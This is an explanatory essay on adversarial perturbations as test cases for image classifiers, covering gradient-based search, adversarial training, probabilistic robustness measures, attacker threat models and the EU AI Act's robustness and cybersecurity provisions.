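# Whether adversarial perturbations are valid test cases for image classifiers

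## Test cases, image classifiers and small perturbations

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "golden retriever" or "garbage truck". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, found by search, that makes the classifier return a wrong label. The change can be too small for a person to see. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) reported the effect in classifiers that were otherwise very accurate, and many later papers have studied how to find such perturbations and how to train classifiers to withstand them.

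A classifier can be right about a photograph and wrong about a perturbed copy that looks identical. Testers disagree about whether this is a defect. Some say it is, as they would of any program that gives two answers to what its users see as a single input. Others reply that no camera would have produced the copy, and that a failure on it matters only where somebody wants the classifier to fail. Deciding between them takes several separate judgements, which depend on what a classifier computes, what counts as a test, and how the search for a perturbation works.

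### What a classifier computes

A digital image is a list of numbers, each giving the brightness of one colour at one pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. A photograph from CIFAR-10, a widely used research collection with ten classes, measures 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. Images from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, are usually given to the classifier as about 150,000 numbers. The classifiers discussed here are deep neural networks, which use many layers of arithmetic to compute a confidence for each label and predict the label with the highest confidence.

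The arithmetic contains millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set them by training the network on images that people have already labelled (the training data). For each image, they compute a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label low confidence. They then use the gradient of the loss to shift every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat this many times. Adversarial perturbations are found using the gradient of the same loss with respect to the pixels instead of the parameters.

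A network can do well on its training images by memorising them, so developers hold back some labelled images and measure accuracy on those. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) defines a classifier's correctness as the probability that it labels an input correctly when that input is drawn from the data it will meet in future. Accuracy on the held-out test set estimates that probability only if future images resemble the held-out ones, and the paper notes that test data usually fail to represent future data fully. According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), test error is the best unbiased estimate of the error rate on the distribution from which the test set was drawn. So 95% accuracy on photographs taken in daylight does not establish how accurate the classifier will be on photographs taken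 at dusk.

### Test cases and the missing answer

To learn about other images, a tester needs other test cases. A test case is an input together with the output the system should give for it, and the hard part is determining that output. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, use the term "test oracle" for a procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect. If a program has a formal specification, a computer can check outputs against it. Otherwise a person must check them one by one, and the effort this takes limits how much testing can be automated. The oracle problem is the difficulty of knowing the correct output for a new input without asking a person.

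Classifiers suffer from it badly, since developers build them to supply answers that nobody has yet written down. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, state the matter in a notation that is useful from here on. Let *O*(*x*) be the correct label of an image *x*, as an ideal oracle would give it, and let *f*pred(*x*) be the label the classifier predicts. A test with input *x* fails if

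*f*pred(*x*) ≠ *O*(*x*).

The definition is simple, but nobody can apply it directly because nobody has *O*. A developer who had it would have no reason to train a classifier to approximate it. People can stand in for *O* on a few thousand images, but Dunn and colleagues judge it too expensive to ask them about every input a test generator produces.

Testers usually avoid labelling each new image by reusing an existing label. They take an image *x* that a person has already labelled, make a new image *x*′ similar enough that the same label should apply, and assume that *O*(*x*′) = *O*(*x*). This technique comes from conventional software testing, where such relations are called metamorphic relations. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with the sine function. If a program gives different values for sin(*x*) and sin(π − *x*), it contains an error, and the tester can tell this without knowing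 the correct value of either. Similarly, a very slightly altered photograph of a lion is still a photograph of a lion. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes replacing the human labeller with a heuristic one that "copies labels from nearby points".

No one then has to label the new images, so a computer can generate and score test cases unattended. But Dunn and colleagues point out that if every new image must lie within a fixed distance of a labelled one, the tests can expose only faults in which a change of that size alters the output. A classifier that tells castles from palaces by the clouds in the sky could pass all of them. Whether a small distance guarantees an unchanged label is a separate question, and the answer is less obvious than it seems.

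### Measuring a small change

"Within a fixed distance" needs a definition of distance, and two are in common use. Take an image of only four pixels, in grey, with values

(100, 150, 200, 50),

and two altered copies of it: (96, 154, 196, 54) and (108, 150, 200, 50).

The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. It is 4 for the copy in which every pixel changed a little, and 8 for the copy in which one pixel changed a lot. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It is 8 for both copies, since √(16 + 16 + 16 + 16) and √64 both equal 8.

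The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest distance a test allows. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4, the tester may use the copy with four small changes and must reject the other. Researchers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8 brightness steps becomes 8/255. RobustBench is a public ranking of classifiers trained to resist perturbations, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares its entries with ordinary classifiers. RobustBench sets ε at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet under ℓ∞, and at 0.5 for CIFAR-10 under ℓ2. Budgets under different distances are not interchangeable. Moving all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget for the same images.

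Goodfellow and colleagues argued for measuring change by ℓ∞ because an ordinary image file stores each value in 8 bits and discards anything finer than 1/255 of the scale, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller changes. The argument is sound for changes that small, but the budgets in use are four and eight times larger. In their experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of a quarter of the whole scale. They justified this by noting that the digits are nearly pure black and white and that people can still read the altered ones without trouble. The customary budgets are therefore based on what people can see rather than on the precision of the file.

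### How the search works

A budget defines a region around each labelled image, and the tester searches that region for an image that the classifier gets wrong. The standard method is projected gradient descent. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes the version for the ℓ∞ distance as follows.

1. Take an image *x* with known label *y*, and start from a random point within distance ε of it.
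2. Compute the loss for the label *y*, and its gradient with respect to the pixel values. In training, the image stays fixed and the parameters move. Here the parameters stay fixed and the image moves.
3. Change every pixel value by a small step α, in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If any value now lies more than ε from its original, set it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds. If the classifier's label for the resulting image differs from *y*, the test has failed.

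In symbols, with *L* for the loss, θ for the parameters and Π for the projection, each round computes

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ + α · sign ∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*) ).

(The method climbs the loss; the "descent" in its name refers to the loss with its sign reversed.)

The four-pixel image shows why this works so well. Suppose a toy classifier multiplies the four values by 0.5, −1, 1 and −0.5, adds the results, subtracts 65, and outputs "sound fruit" if the total is positive and "bruised" if it is negative. The original (100, 150, 200, 50) scores 10, so it is classified as "sound fruit". Suppose also that the budget is 4, the step is 2 and, for simplicity, the search starts from the original. Lowering the score means lowering the first and third pixels and raising the second and fourth. One round gives (98, 152, 198, 52), which scores 4. A second gives (96, 154, 196, 54), which scores −2 and is classified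 as "bruised". A third round would move each pixel 6 away from its original value, and the projection would bring it back to 4 away.

No pixel moved by more than 4 steps in 255, but the label changed because all four movements pushed the score the same way. If the tester had added or subtracted 4 at random for each pixel, only one of the sixteen possible combinations would have changed the label. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that this effect grows with the size of the image. In a sum over *n* pixel values with weights of average size *m*, coordinated changes of ε shift the total by ε*mn*, though no single value changes by more than ε. For an image with 150,000 values, the total shift is 150,000ε*m*.

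In a real network the gradient changes as the image moves, so the search takes many small steps. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues had used earlier, takes a single step of full size ε. Mądry and colleagues tested both attacks on the same CIFAR-10 classifier, which they had trained to resist perturbations, at a budget of 8. Its accuracy was 56.1% against the single step, 50.0% against seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% against twenty.

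A successful search is therefore more trustworthy than a failed one, because it produces a specific image that anyone can run again, whereas a better search might have succeeded where the first one failed. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) explains that this makes accuracy under attack only an upper bound on the true figure. Mądry and colleagues found some reassurance when they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they could not rule out rare, isolated points with a far higher loss.

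A tester can also drop the fixed budget and look for the smallest change that alters the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) define an adversarial perturbation this way in *DeepFool*, measuring its size in ℓ2. For a classifier that only adds up weighted pixels, the smallest change moves the image in a straight line to the nearest point on the boundary between the two labels. In the toy example, this changes the pixels by −2, +4, −4 and +2, a distance of about 6.3, compared with 8 for the copy that projected gradient descent found. This change lands exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool adds 2% to cross it. For a real network, the method treats the boundary as straight, moves the image, and repeats. The result is a distance for every image instead of a pass or fail. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found perturbations about five times smaller, on average, than those of the cruder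 fast gradient sign method, so a tester relying on that method would have thought the same classifiers much more robust than they were.

### Training on the failures

A developer who can produce thousands of failing inputs can also train on them. Szegedy and colleagues tried this, but their search was too slow for regular use. Goodfellow and colleagues made it practical with the single-step method. On their perturbed digits, a network had an error rate of 89.4% after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training.

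Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with projected gradient descent. For each batch of training images, the procedure searches for perturbations against the network as it then stands, substitutes the perturbed images for the originals, keeps the original labels, and updates the parameters in the ordinary way. The next batch meets a slightly different network, so the search has to begin again. They wrote the aim as

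min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ],

where δ is any perturbation within the budget. The inner part is the attack and the outer part is the training. It is expensive: a seven-step search adds seven gradient computations to every update. It also leans on the borrowed label twice over, since the label that marks a test as failed is the one the network then learns to give. If the label is wrong for some perturbed image, the training teaches the mistake.

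Adversarial training makes classifiers more robust, within limits, but somewhat lowers their accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 classifier that scored 45.8% under the strongest of Mądry and colleagues' attacks scored 87.3% on unaltered images, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of network with ordinary training. Results have since improved much. Among the 186 models that Bunzel examined, the most robust on CIFAR-10 scores 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.3% under attack. The thirty ImageNet models average 73.1% on unaltered images and 46.7% under attack. Their accuracy on unaltered images averages 8.5 points below that of ordinarily trained networks of matching design.

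The tester's original question therefore remains, even for the best of these classifiers. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Swin-L, a large ImageNet network whose training used a three-step search at 4/255. On a sample of 1,000 images, the network classified 79.7% correctly without alteration and 62.3% correctly under attack. So for at least 17.4% of the images, it classifies the original correctly but misclassifies some altered copy within the budget.

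### Where the test came from

Szegedy and colleagues found the effect while studying how neural networks represent image content. They expected a network that did well on unseen photographs to be stable under tiny changes, because a tiny change cannot turn one kind of object into another. To test this, they searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make a network assign a label they chose, and they found one for every image they tried, in every network they studied. In one case they altered a set of correctly classified photographs until the network labelled all of them "ostrich", with an average distortion of 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two brightness steps in 255. Random noise was much less effective. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but it misclassified every adversarially altered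 digit, even though these looked almost unchanged.

Despite the name "adversarial examples", the early observations of these altered images had "no security motivation attached", according to a retrospective by Gilmer and colleagues five years later, in 2018. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fixed budget by proposing to count errors within a norm ball, the set of all images within distance ε of a given one. Goodfellow also co-wrote the retrospective, so its account of the purpose carries some weight. Gilmer and colleagues describe the norm ball as a toy problem, chosen because evaluation would be easy, in the hope that a solution would generalise to harder problems. They add that the best solutions mostly optimise the score itself and seem not to have generalised to other kinds of attack.

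The norm ball became standard because a computer can score it without human help. That is a strong reason to use it for comparing research methods, but a much weaker reason to think that the images inside the ball resemble those any particular classifier will encounter in use.

### One classifier, two uses

The inputs a classifier will receive depend on where its owner deploys it. The same network design could be trained with the same recipe for two jobs that differ only in the labels.

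In the first job, the classifier sorts apples at a packing plant. A camera above a conveyor photographs each apple under fixed lamps, the classifier labels it "sound" or "bruised", and a mechanical arm pushes the bruised ones aside. The images go from the camera to the classifier without leaving the building, and nobody at the plant gains from a wrong label. The images still vary, because the lamps age, dust settles on the lens and a new orchard supplies redder apples.

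In the second job, the network filters uploads to a website. Users can upload any image they like, and the network labels it "allowed" or "banned" before anyone else can see it. Most users have no interest in the filter, but a few want to get a banned picture through. They can crop it, draw on it or alter its pixels, and keep trying until the site closes their account.

A tester could run projected gradient descent on both classifiers with the same budget and report the same share of failures. A failing image could reach the plant's classifier only if the camera happened to produce it, whereas a user who had computed one could upload it to the website.

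## Decide which property the test should measure

Even if the apple sorter and the upload filter misclassified exactly the same images, one could be acceptable and the other not. The plant's owner wants to know how often the sorter will be wrong about the apples that pass under its camera, so the test should measure generalisation robustness, which is accuracy on the varied inputs met in use when nobody selects them to cause errors. The website's owner needs that figure too, since most uploads are innocent, but must also know whether somebody trying to cause an error could succeed. Thataspect is measured by adversarial robustness, the share of inputs with no misclassified image within the perturbation budget, and a classifier can score well on one measure and badly on the other.

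### One set of errors, several measures

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) bases its definitions on the error set, *E*, which contains every image that the classifier gets wrong. In the earlier notation, *x* belongs to *E* if *f*pred(*x*) ≠ *O*(*x*). A trained classifier has a single, fixed error set, but testers can search for it in different ways.

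Let *p* be the distribution of natural images from which the training photographs came, and let *q* be the distribution that results from corrupting such images at random, for example with noise. Let *d*(*x*, *E*) be the distance from an image to the nearest error. Then

test error = P(*x* ∈ *E*), with *x* drawn from *p*;

corruption robustness = P(*x* ∉ *E*), with *x* drawn from *q*;

adversarial robustness = P(*d*(*x*, *E*) > ε), with *x* drawn from *p*.

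Test error and corruption robustness are both defined by drawing an image and checking whether the classifier gets it wrong. Test error draws the image from *p* and corruption robustness draws it from *q*, so if *q* is the same as *p*, corruption robustness is accuracy, or one minus the test error. Generalisation robustness is defined the same way, but the image is drawn from those the classifier will be used on. Nobody can sample those images before deployment, so testers substitute a *q* that they construct themselves.

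To measure adversarial robustness, the tester draws a starting image at random, as before, and then checks whether any error lies within ε of it. The result is an average over starting images of the worst case around each one. Perturbations are not weighted by probability, so a starting image fails whether it has one misclassified neighbour or a million. An image that the classifier already gets wrong is at distance zero from *E* and counts as a failure, so adversarial robustness can never exceed accuracy on the same images.

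*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes adversarial perturbations, which depend on both the image and the classifier, from random noise, which is statistically independent of both. A tester could therefore generate the noise before the classifier existed.

### Average case and worst case

Suppose classifier A correctly classifies 100 images. Each image has a million neighbours within the perturbation budget, all equally likely to arise by chance, and A misclassifies exactly one neighbour of each image. Its average robustness is 99.9999%, but its adversarial robustness is zero because every image has a misclassified neighbour.

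Classifier B, by contrast, classifies every neighbour correctly for 90 of the images but gets half the neighbours wrong for the other ten.

| | Random neighbours classified correctly | Images with no misclassified neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 99.9999% | 0% |
| Classifier B | 95% | 90% |

If the neighbours represent the ordinary variation in the plant's photographs, A will misjudge about one apple in a million for this reason and B will misjudge 50,000, so the plant should buy A. On the website, someone able to search the neighbourhood could get all 100 pictures past A but only ten past B, so the site should prefer B. Somebody has to choose the measure before further testing can settle which classifier is "more robust".

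The example also shows why random sampling is a poor way to look for worst cases. A tester who drew 10,000 neighbours of each image, a million in all, would have a 37% chance of seeing no failure from A. An uploader guessing at random would need an average of a million attempts per picture to find a failure. A's score of zero therefore matters only against an opponent with a better method than guessing, such as projected gradient descent. Whether such an opponent exists must be judged separately.

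Real classifiers can resemble A. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on 229 models. One of its CIFAR-10 networks, with ordinary training, classified 94.85% of unaltered images correctly but none under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. With random noise of up to 0.03 added to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, the network still gave the right label 97.64% of the time for images it had classified correctly without noise.

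The two properties can move in opposite directions while a network is learning. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) took a network trained on 14 million general images and trained it further on narrower tasks, measuring it repeatedly during this training. On Caltech256, a collection of images of everyday objects, accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 training steps for several of their methods. Adversarial robustness, at a budget of only 1/255, reached about 25% near step 400 and then declined to about 10%. In a separate experiment, they trained on one style of picture and tested on others, such as sketches instead of photographs. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles closely tracked ordinary accuracy and showed no such decline. A developer who used adversarial robustness to decide when to stop training would therefore stop at a different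 point from one who used accuracy on new kinds of picture.

### How often a classifier fails near an image

A tester can report a measure between a plain average and an absolute worst case by estimating, for each image, the probability that a random neighbour is misclassified. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) explains that adversarial robustness depends only on whether the probability of a correct answer is below one, not on how far below.

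Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed the measure because they saw two faults in the pass-or-fail question. Once a tester finds a failing input, the answer is "not robust", with no indication of degree. If there is no failing input, proving so can take more computation than anyone has. They argued that most applications can accept some risk, and that a manufacturer of driverless cars, say, needs to know how large it is. Their measure is

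*I* = P(*s*(*X*) ≥ 0),

where *X* is a random neighbour of the image, drawn from a distribution that the tester specifies, and *s* is the highest score the classifier gives to any wrong label minus the score it gives to the right one. Later papers call 1 − *I* the probabilistic robustness of the classifier at that image.

If *I* is one in a million, simple sampling needs many millions of draws to estimate it. Webb and colleagues instead used multi-level splitting, a method from the 1950s for estimating the probability of rare events. The tester draws, say, 10,000 neighbours, keeps the 1,000 closest to failing, and replaces the rest with copies of these. The tester then makes a series of small random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that would leave it further from failing than all of the 1,000 kept. The tester repeats the selection and changes until failures are common. Each round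 accounts for a factor of ten, so an event with a probability of one in a million takes about six rounds.

For a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide, exact proofs showed that 172 of 500 properties could fail. Splitting found a failure for all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Simple sampling took about three minutes and ten billion draws per property, and missed eight. For an image classifier with about two million parameters, however, splitting took five to fifteen minutes per estimate. At that speed, a test set of 10,000 images would occupy one machine for five to fifteen weeks.

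Webb and colleagues acknowledged that, against an effective adversary, a tester may care more about the distance to the closest failing input than about how common such inputs are, which their method estimates. They also acknowledged that the method can miss failures that occupy too small a region. Like a gradient search, the method is conclusive only when it finds a failure. If it finds none, the tester has a statistical estimate that failures are very rare.

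Other methods balance computation against certainty differently. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) considers computing the exact share of inputs that violate a requirement. This belongs to a class of counting problems with no known efficient algorithm and is infeasible for even moderately large networks, so the paper offers bounds that hold with a stated probability. *PROVEN* (2018) starts from worst-case certificates, which prove that no perturbation up to some size changes the label, and derives probabilistic ones with almost no extra computation. Accepting 99.99% confidence instead of certainty improved the certificates by up to about 75%. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) warns that approximate estimates may miss failing inputs and so make a classifier look more robust than it is, and bases its own estimates on exact statistics.

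### Setting a tolerance

An estimate for each image still has to become a figure for the classifier. Averaging is one way, but a few very fragile images can then hide among many sturdy ones. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, let the tester set a tolerance ρ and count the images whose neighbours fail no more often than that:

ProbAcc(ρ) = the share of images for which P(a random neighbour is classified correctly) ≥ 1 − ρ.

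With a tolerance of 1%, classifier A scores 100% and classifier B scores 90%. As the tolerance ρ shrinks towards zero, the measure approaches adversarial robustness, except that it misses errors so rare that random sampling would never find them.

Robey and colleagues also trained networks to do well on this measure by concentrating on the random neighbours with the highest loss. The conclusion one draws from their CIFAR-10 results, for a budget of 8/255, depends heavily on which column one reads.

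| Training | Unaltered images | Random neighbours | ProbAcc(0.01) | Under projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

If this kind of random noise were a fair model of the plant's camera, the plant should choose the network in the bottom row. The website should not use that network, because an attack succeeds on more than 99% of images.

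Robey and colleagues give a theoretical reason for allowing a tolerance. In a simplified problem with two classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points, they compared the best achievable robustness with the best achievable accuracy. The gap between them shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, for any tolerance above zero, but remains when the tolerance is zero. On this account, guarding against very rare perturbations causes much of the accuracy loss in adversarial training. Guarding against them is wasteful at the plant, but an attacker on the website would look for them.

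Robey and colleagues say their training takes considerably less computation than adversarial training, but this is unclear. When *PRBench* timed the two on the same kind of network, each pass through the training data took 61 seconds for their method and 30 seconds for adversarial training with projected gradient descent. Small samples can also mislead a tester who measures ProbAcc. Suppose the tolerance is 1% and the tester draws 100 neighbours of each image, passing the image if at most one fails. An image whose true failure rate is 2% would pass about 40% of the time.

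More recent training methods try to combine the two aims. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) consider probabilistic robustness generally intractable to compute directly, so they train a network to raise a lower bound on it. They generate adversarial images but give the most extreme ones less weight, so that the worst case does not dominate training.

### Which random changes?

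All these probabilities depend on the distribution from which the tester draws neighbours. Independent noise on every pixel is easy to generate, but a camera above a conveyor belt is more likely to produce motion blur. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, replaced pixel noise with changes that could plausibly affect a microscope image. They tested networks that sort pictures of bowel tissue into nine classes. A network with 90.68% accuracy on unaltered images had a probabilistic robustness of 77.03% under changes of colour saturation, 66.03% under defocus and 40.20% under motion blur. A larger and more accurate network was barely more robust under motion blur, at 40.74%. Readers can't interpret a robustness figure for either network unless they know which corruption was tested.

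If the tester does not know the distribution, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, suggest looking for the least favourable one within some permitted family. They prove that the resulting figure lies between the other two:

adversarial robustness ≤ robustness under the least favourable distribution ≤ probabilistic robustness under any distribution in the family.

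If the family of distributions includes those that put all their weight on one perturbation, the new measure equals adversarial robustness. The choice of family therefore determines how pessimistic the test is. Wang and colleagues used mixtures of bell-shaped distributions, fitted by gradient descent over 50 passes through the training data. For one CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 16/255, they estimated robustness at 97.21% under uniform noise, 76.29% under the fitted distribution and 0% under AutoAttack.

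The middle figure is probably too high. In a further experiment on the same type of network, Wang and colleagues varied what the fitted distribution could depend on. Robustness fell to 64.88% when the distribution could depend on the image's label alone, but only to 76.27% when it could depend on both the label and the image. More freedom should never make the least favourable distribution less harmful, so the fitting must have stopped short of the true minimum.

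### Classification and confusion

Surveys of testing distinguish these properties, though not always in the same way. The 2019 survey *Machine Learning Testing* separates correctness from robustness, which it defines as how much a perturbation changes correctness. It treats robustness against adversarial perturbations as a special case, and security as a broader category that also includes threats such as theft of the model. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 400 papers and standards. It reports that a 2020 German specification, DIN SPEC 92001-2, divides robustness into adversarial robustness, which it classes as a security concern, and corruption robustness, which it classes as a safety concern. Adversarial robustness assumes an active opponent who adapts to each defence, while corruption robustness concerns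 natural causes such as ageing hardware.

Other standards separate robustness from security less clearly. A 2022 draft of ISO/IEC 25059, an international quality model for AI systems, defines robustness as the degree to which a system maintains its performance "under any circumstances", and lists unseen, biased, adversarial and invalid inputs together. Wang, Ai and colleagues conclude that research and practice often treat robustness and security as equivalent, despite attempts to separate them.

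The confusion leads to claims that understate or overstate robustness. If a test report gave the ordinarily trained network in *PRBench* a robustness of 0%, the apple plant might reject a sorter that copes well with noise. If the report gave the same network a robustness of 97.64%, the website might install a filter that fails on every image under attack. Both numbers are accurate, but each measures the wrong property for its reader. Neither number describes the whole machine, which may also have a second camera or a person checking the rejects. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) treats getting from a model's robustness to claims about the system around it as a separate challenge.

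Two reports that name the same property can still differ in which images they count. *PRBench* calculates robustness to noise only over images that the network classified correctly without noise, but it calculates accuracy under attack over all images. This is why the network's figure under noise, 97.64%, can be higher than its accuracy without noise, 94.85%. The choice affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that adversarial training improves robustness to random noise "for free". Under noise of up to 0.03, an adversarially trained network kept the right label 99.63% of the time, compared with 97.64% for the ordinary one. But the adversarially trained network had classified only 83.83% of the images correctly without noise. Leaving aside any wrong labels that noise happens to correct, multiplying by initial accuracy gives about 83.5% of all images for the adversarially trained network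 and 92.6% for the ordinary one, which reverses their ranking. Under heavier noise, of up to 0.12, the adversarially trained network does better by either method of counting, with about 79.5% of all images against 44.6%.

*PRBench* criticises Robey and colleagues' code for including images that were misclassified before noise was added, on the grounds that a consistently wrong classifier is not robust in any useful sense. However, Robey and colleagues' formula compares each prediction with the correct label, so an image that the classifier consistently gets wrong counts as a failure. Counting all the images estimates how often the classifier will be right in noisy conditions, which is what the plant's owner wants to know, while counting only those it initially got right isolates the effect of the noise.

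### Robustness and cybersecurity in the EU AI Act

European law makes a similar division. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and mentions backup arrangements as one way to achieve this. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It lists adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err) alongside attacks such as training data poisoning.

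The Act thus groups adversarial perturbations with deliberate attacks and covers ordinary disturbances separately. It sets no numerical threshold for either and prescribes no formula. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The original text set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for many of them, so providers should check the current consolidated text.

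Sorting apples and filtering uploads are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but software that classifies tissue for diagnosis can be high-risk through the rules on medical devices. If such software scored 40% under motion blur, that would be relevant to paragraph 4 even if nobody attacked the system. A score under projected gradient descent would be relevant to paragraph 5, and its weight would depend on who could alter the images before they reached the classifier.

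## Ask whether anyone would choose the inputs to cause errors

Testers who would forgive the apple sorter for failing on perturbed images usually reason that such images will never reach it. Their realism argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Chance almost never produces the perturbed images that a search finds.
2. A test should represent the inputs that the classifier will meet in use.
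3. So a failure on a perturbed image matters only where somebody would search for one.

### How well the premises hold

Arithmetic supports the premise about chance for most images. Suppose a classifier adds up 150,000 pixel values with weights of equal size. If each value moves up or down by ε at random, most of the movements cancel, and the total typically shifts about 1/390 as much as it would if they all pushed it the same way. If an image changes label only once the total shifts by a tenth of that maximum, a search finds such a change immediately, but random movements have less than one chance in 10³²⁵ of producing it. If a hundredth of the maximum is enough, the chance rises to about one in 19,000, and a busy camera would take that many images within days. So the premise holds for images the classifier gets right by a wide margin, but not for those it barely gets right. Real networks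 do more than add up pixels, but the ordinarily trained network in *PRBench* handled random noise well and failed on every image under attack, which fits this pattern.

However, the improbability of one exact image is not enough to support the premise, because no camera will again record the exact pixel values of an ordinary test photograph either. That photograph is a useful test because the classifier will probably treat many similar photographs the same way. The realism argument therefore works only if no sizeable group of images encountered in use would be misclassified along with the perturbed image.

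Estimating an error rate requires test inputs that represent use. But programmers looking for faults deliberately try rare inputs, such as an empty file or the date 29 February. A crash on an empty file is worth fixing even if users seldom open one, because the fix is easy and leaves other files unaffected. Gilmer and colleagues accept that the same applies to classifiers, writing that the errors a search finds are "still just errors and are worth removing if possible". But removing them through adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. A plant that bought an adversarially trained network would get more mistakes about its everyday apples in exchange for protection against images it never encounters. The frequency of a rare input therefore matters when fixing the errors it causes would introduce others.

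The conclusion is therefore reasonable for a classifier that nobody would attack. Even if someone would attack a classifier, perturbation tests may not suit it, because the attacker may not need to keep the changes tiny.

### What an attacker wants, knows and can change

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences against adversarial perturbations assumed much the same one. The attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data, may change it by at most ε, and succeeds if the classifier misclassifies the changed image. Gilmer and colleagues examined these assumptions one by one to find out whether any real attacker works under them.

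Some attackers need a particular wrong label (a targeted attack), while others accept any wrong label (an untargeted attack). The upload filter has only two labels, so the two kinds of attack are the same for it. A white-box attacker knows the network's parameters and training data and can compute gradients directly, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, perhaps a limited number of times.

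It also matters who moves first. If attackers settle on a method before the defender builds a classifier, the defender can collect examples of their attacks and train on them. Otherwise, the classifier has to withstand whatever attackers think of next. Most of the defence papers assume this harder case, with a defender who can never update the classifier, but a website can retrain its filter every few months.

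Finally, attackers differ in what they may submit, and here Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five constraints.

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, with changes that no person could detect | None that they found compelling |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
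| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a genuine input | Getting past a face-recognition camera while guards look on |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam that delivers an advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

People who watch a pirated boxing match will put up with cropping or a wide border, so the pirate has no reason to hide the alteration. Somebody who posts intimate pictures to harass a person can alter them visibly as long as that person remains recognisable. Spammers compose their own images rather than starting from a given one.

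Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system where attackers would be limited to indistinguishable perturbations, the constraint closest to the usual tests, and found none that persuaded them. They grant that subtlety often helps, because an attacker may escape notice for longer or find it easier to deny the attack. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one or start with a different image. Even an attacker who needed invisibility would not be bound by a pixel budget, because it is a poor measure of what people can see.

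Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, reaches the same view by asking who would notice an altered image. A system that checks millions of faces has nobody looking at each one, and employing someone to look would defeat the purpose of automating it. This weakens the usual reason for supposing that attackers must be stealthy, which is that somebody would otherwise report the image.

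### Easier ways to cause an error

Papers on defences often mention a stop sign that an attacker has subtly altered to make driverless cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could cover the sign or knock it over instead. Doing so requires no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Wind knocks over signs too, so manufacturers have to make cars that cope with missing signs even if nobody attacks them.

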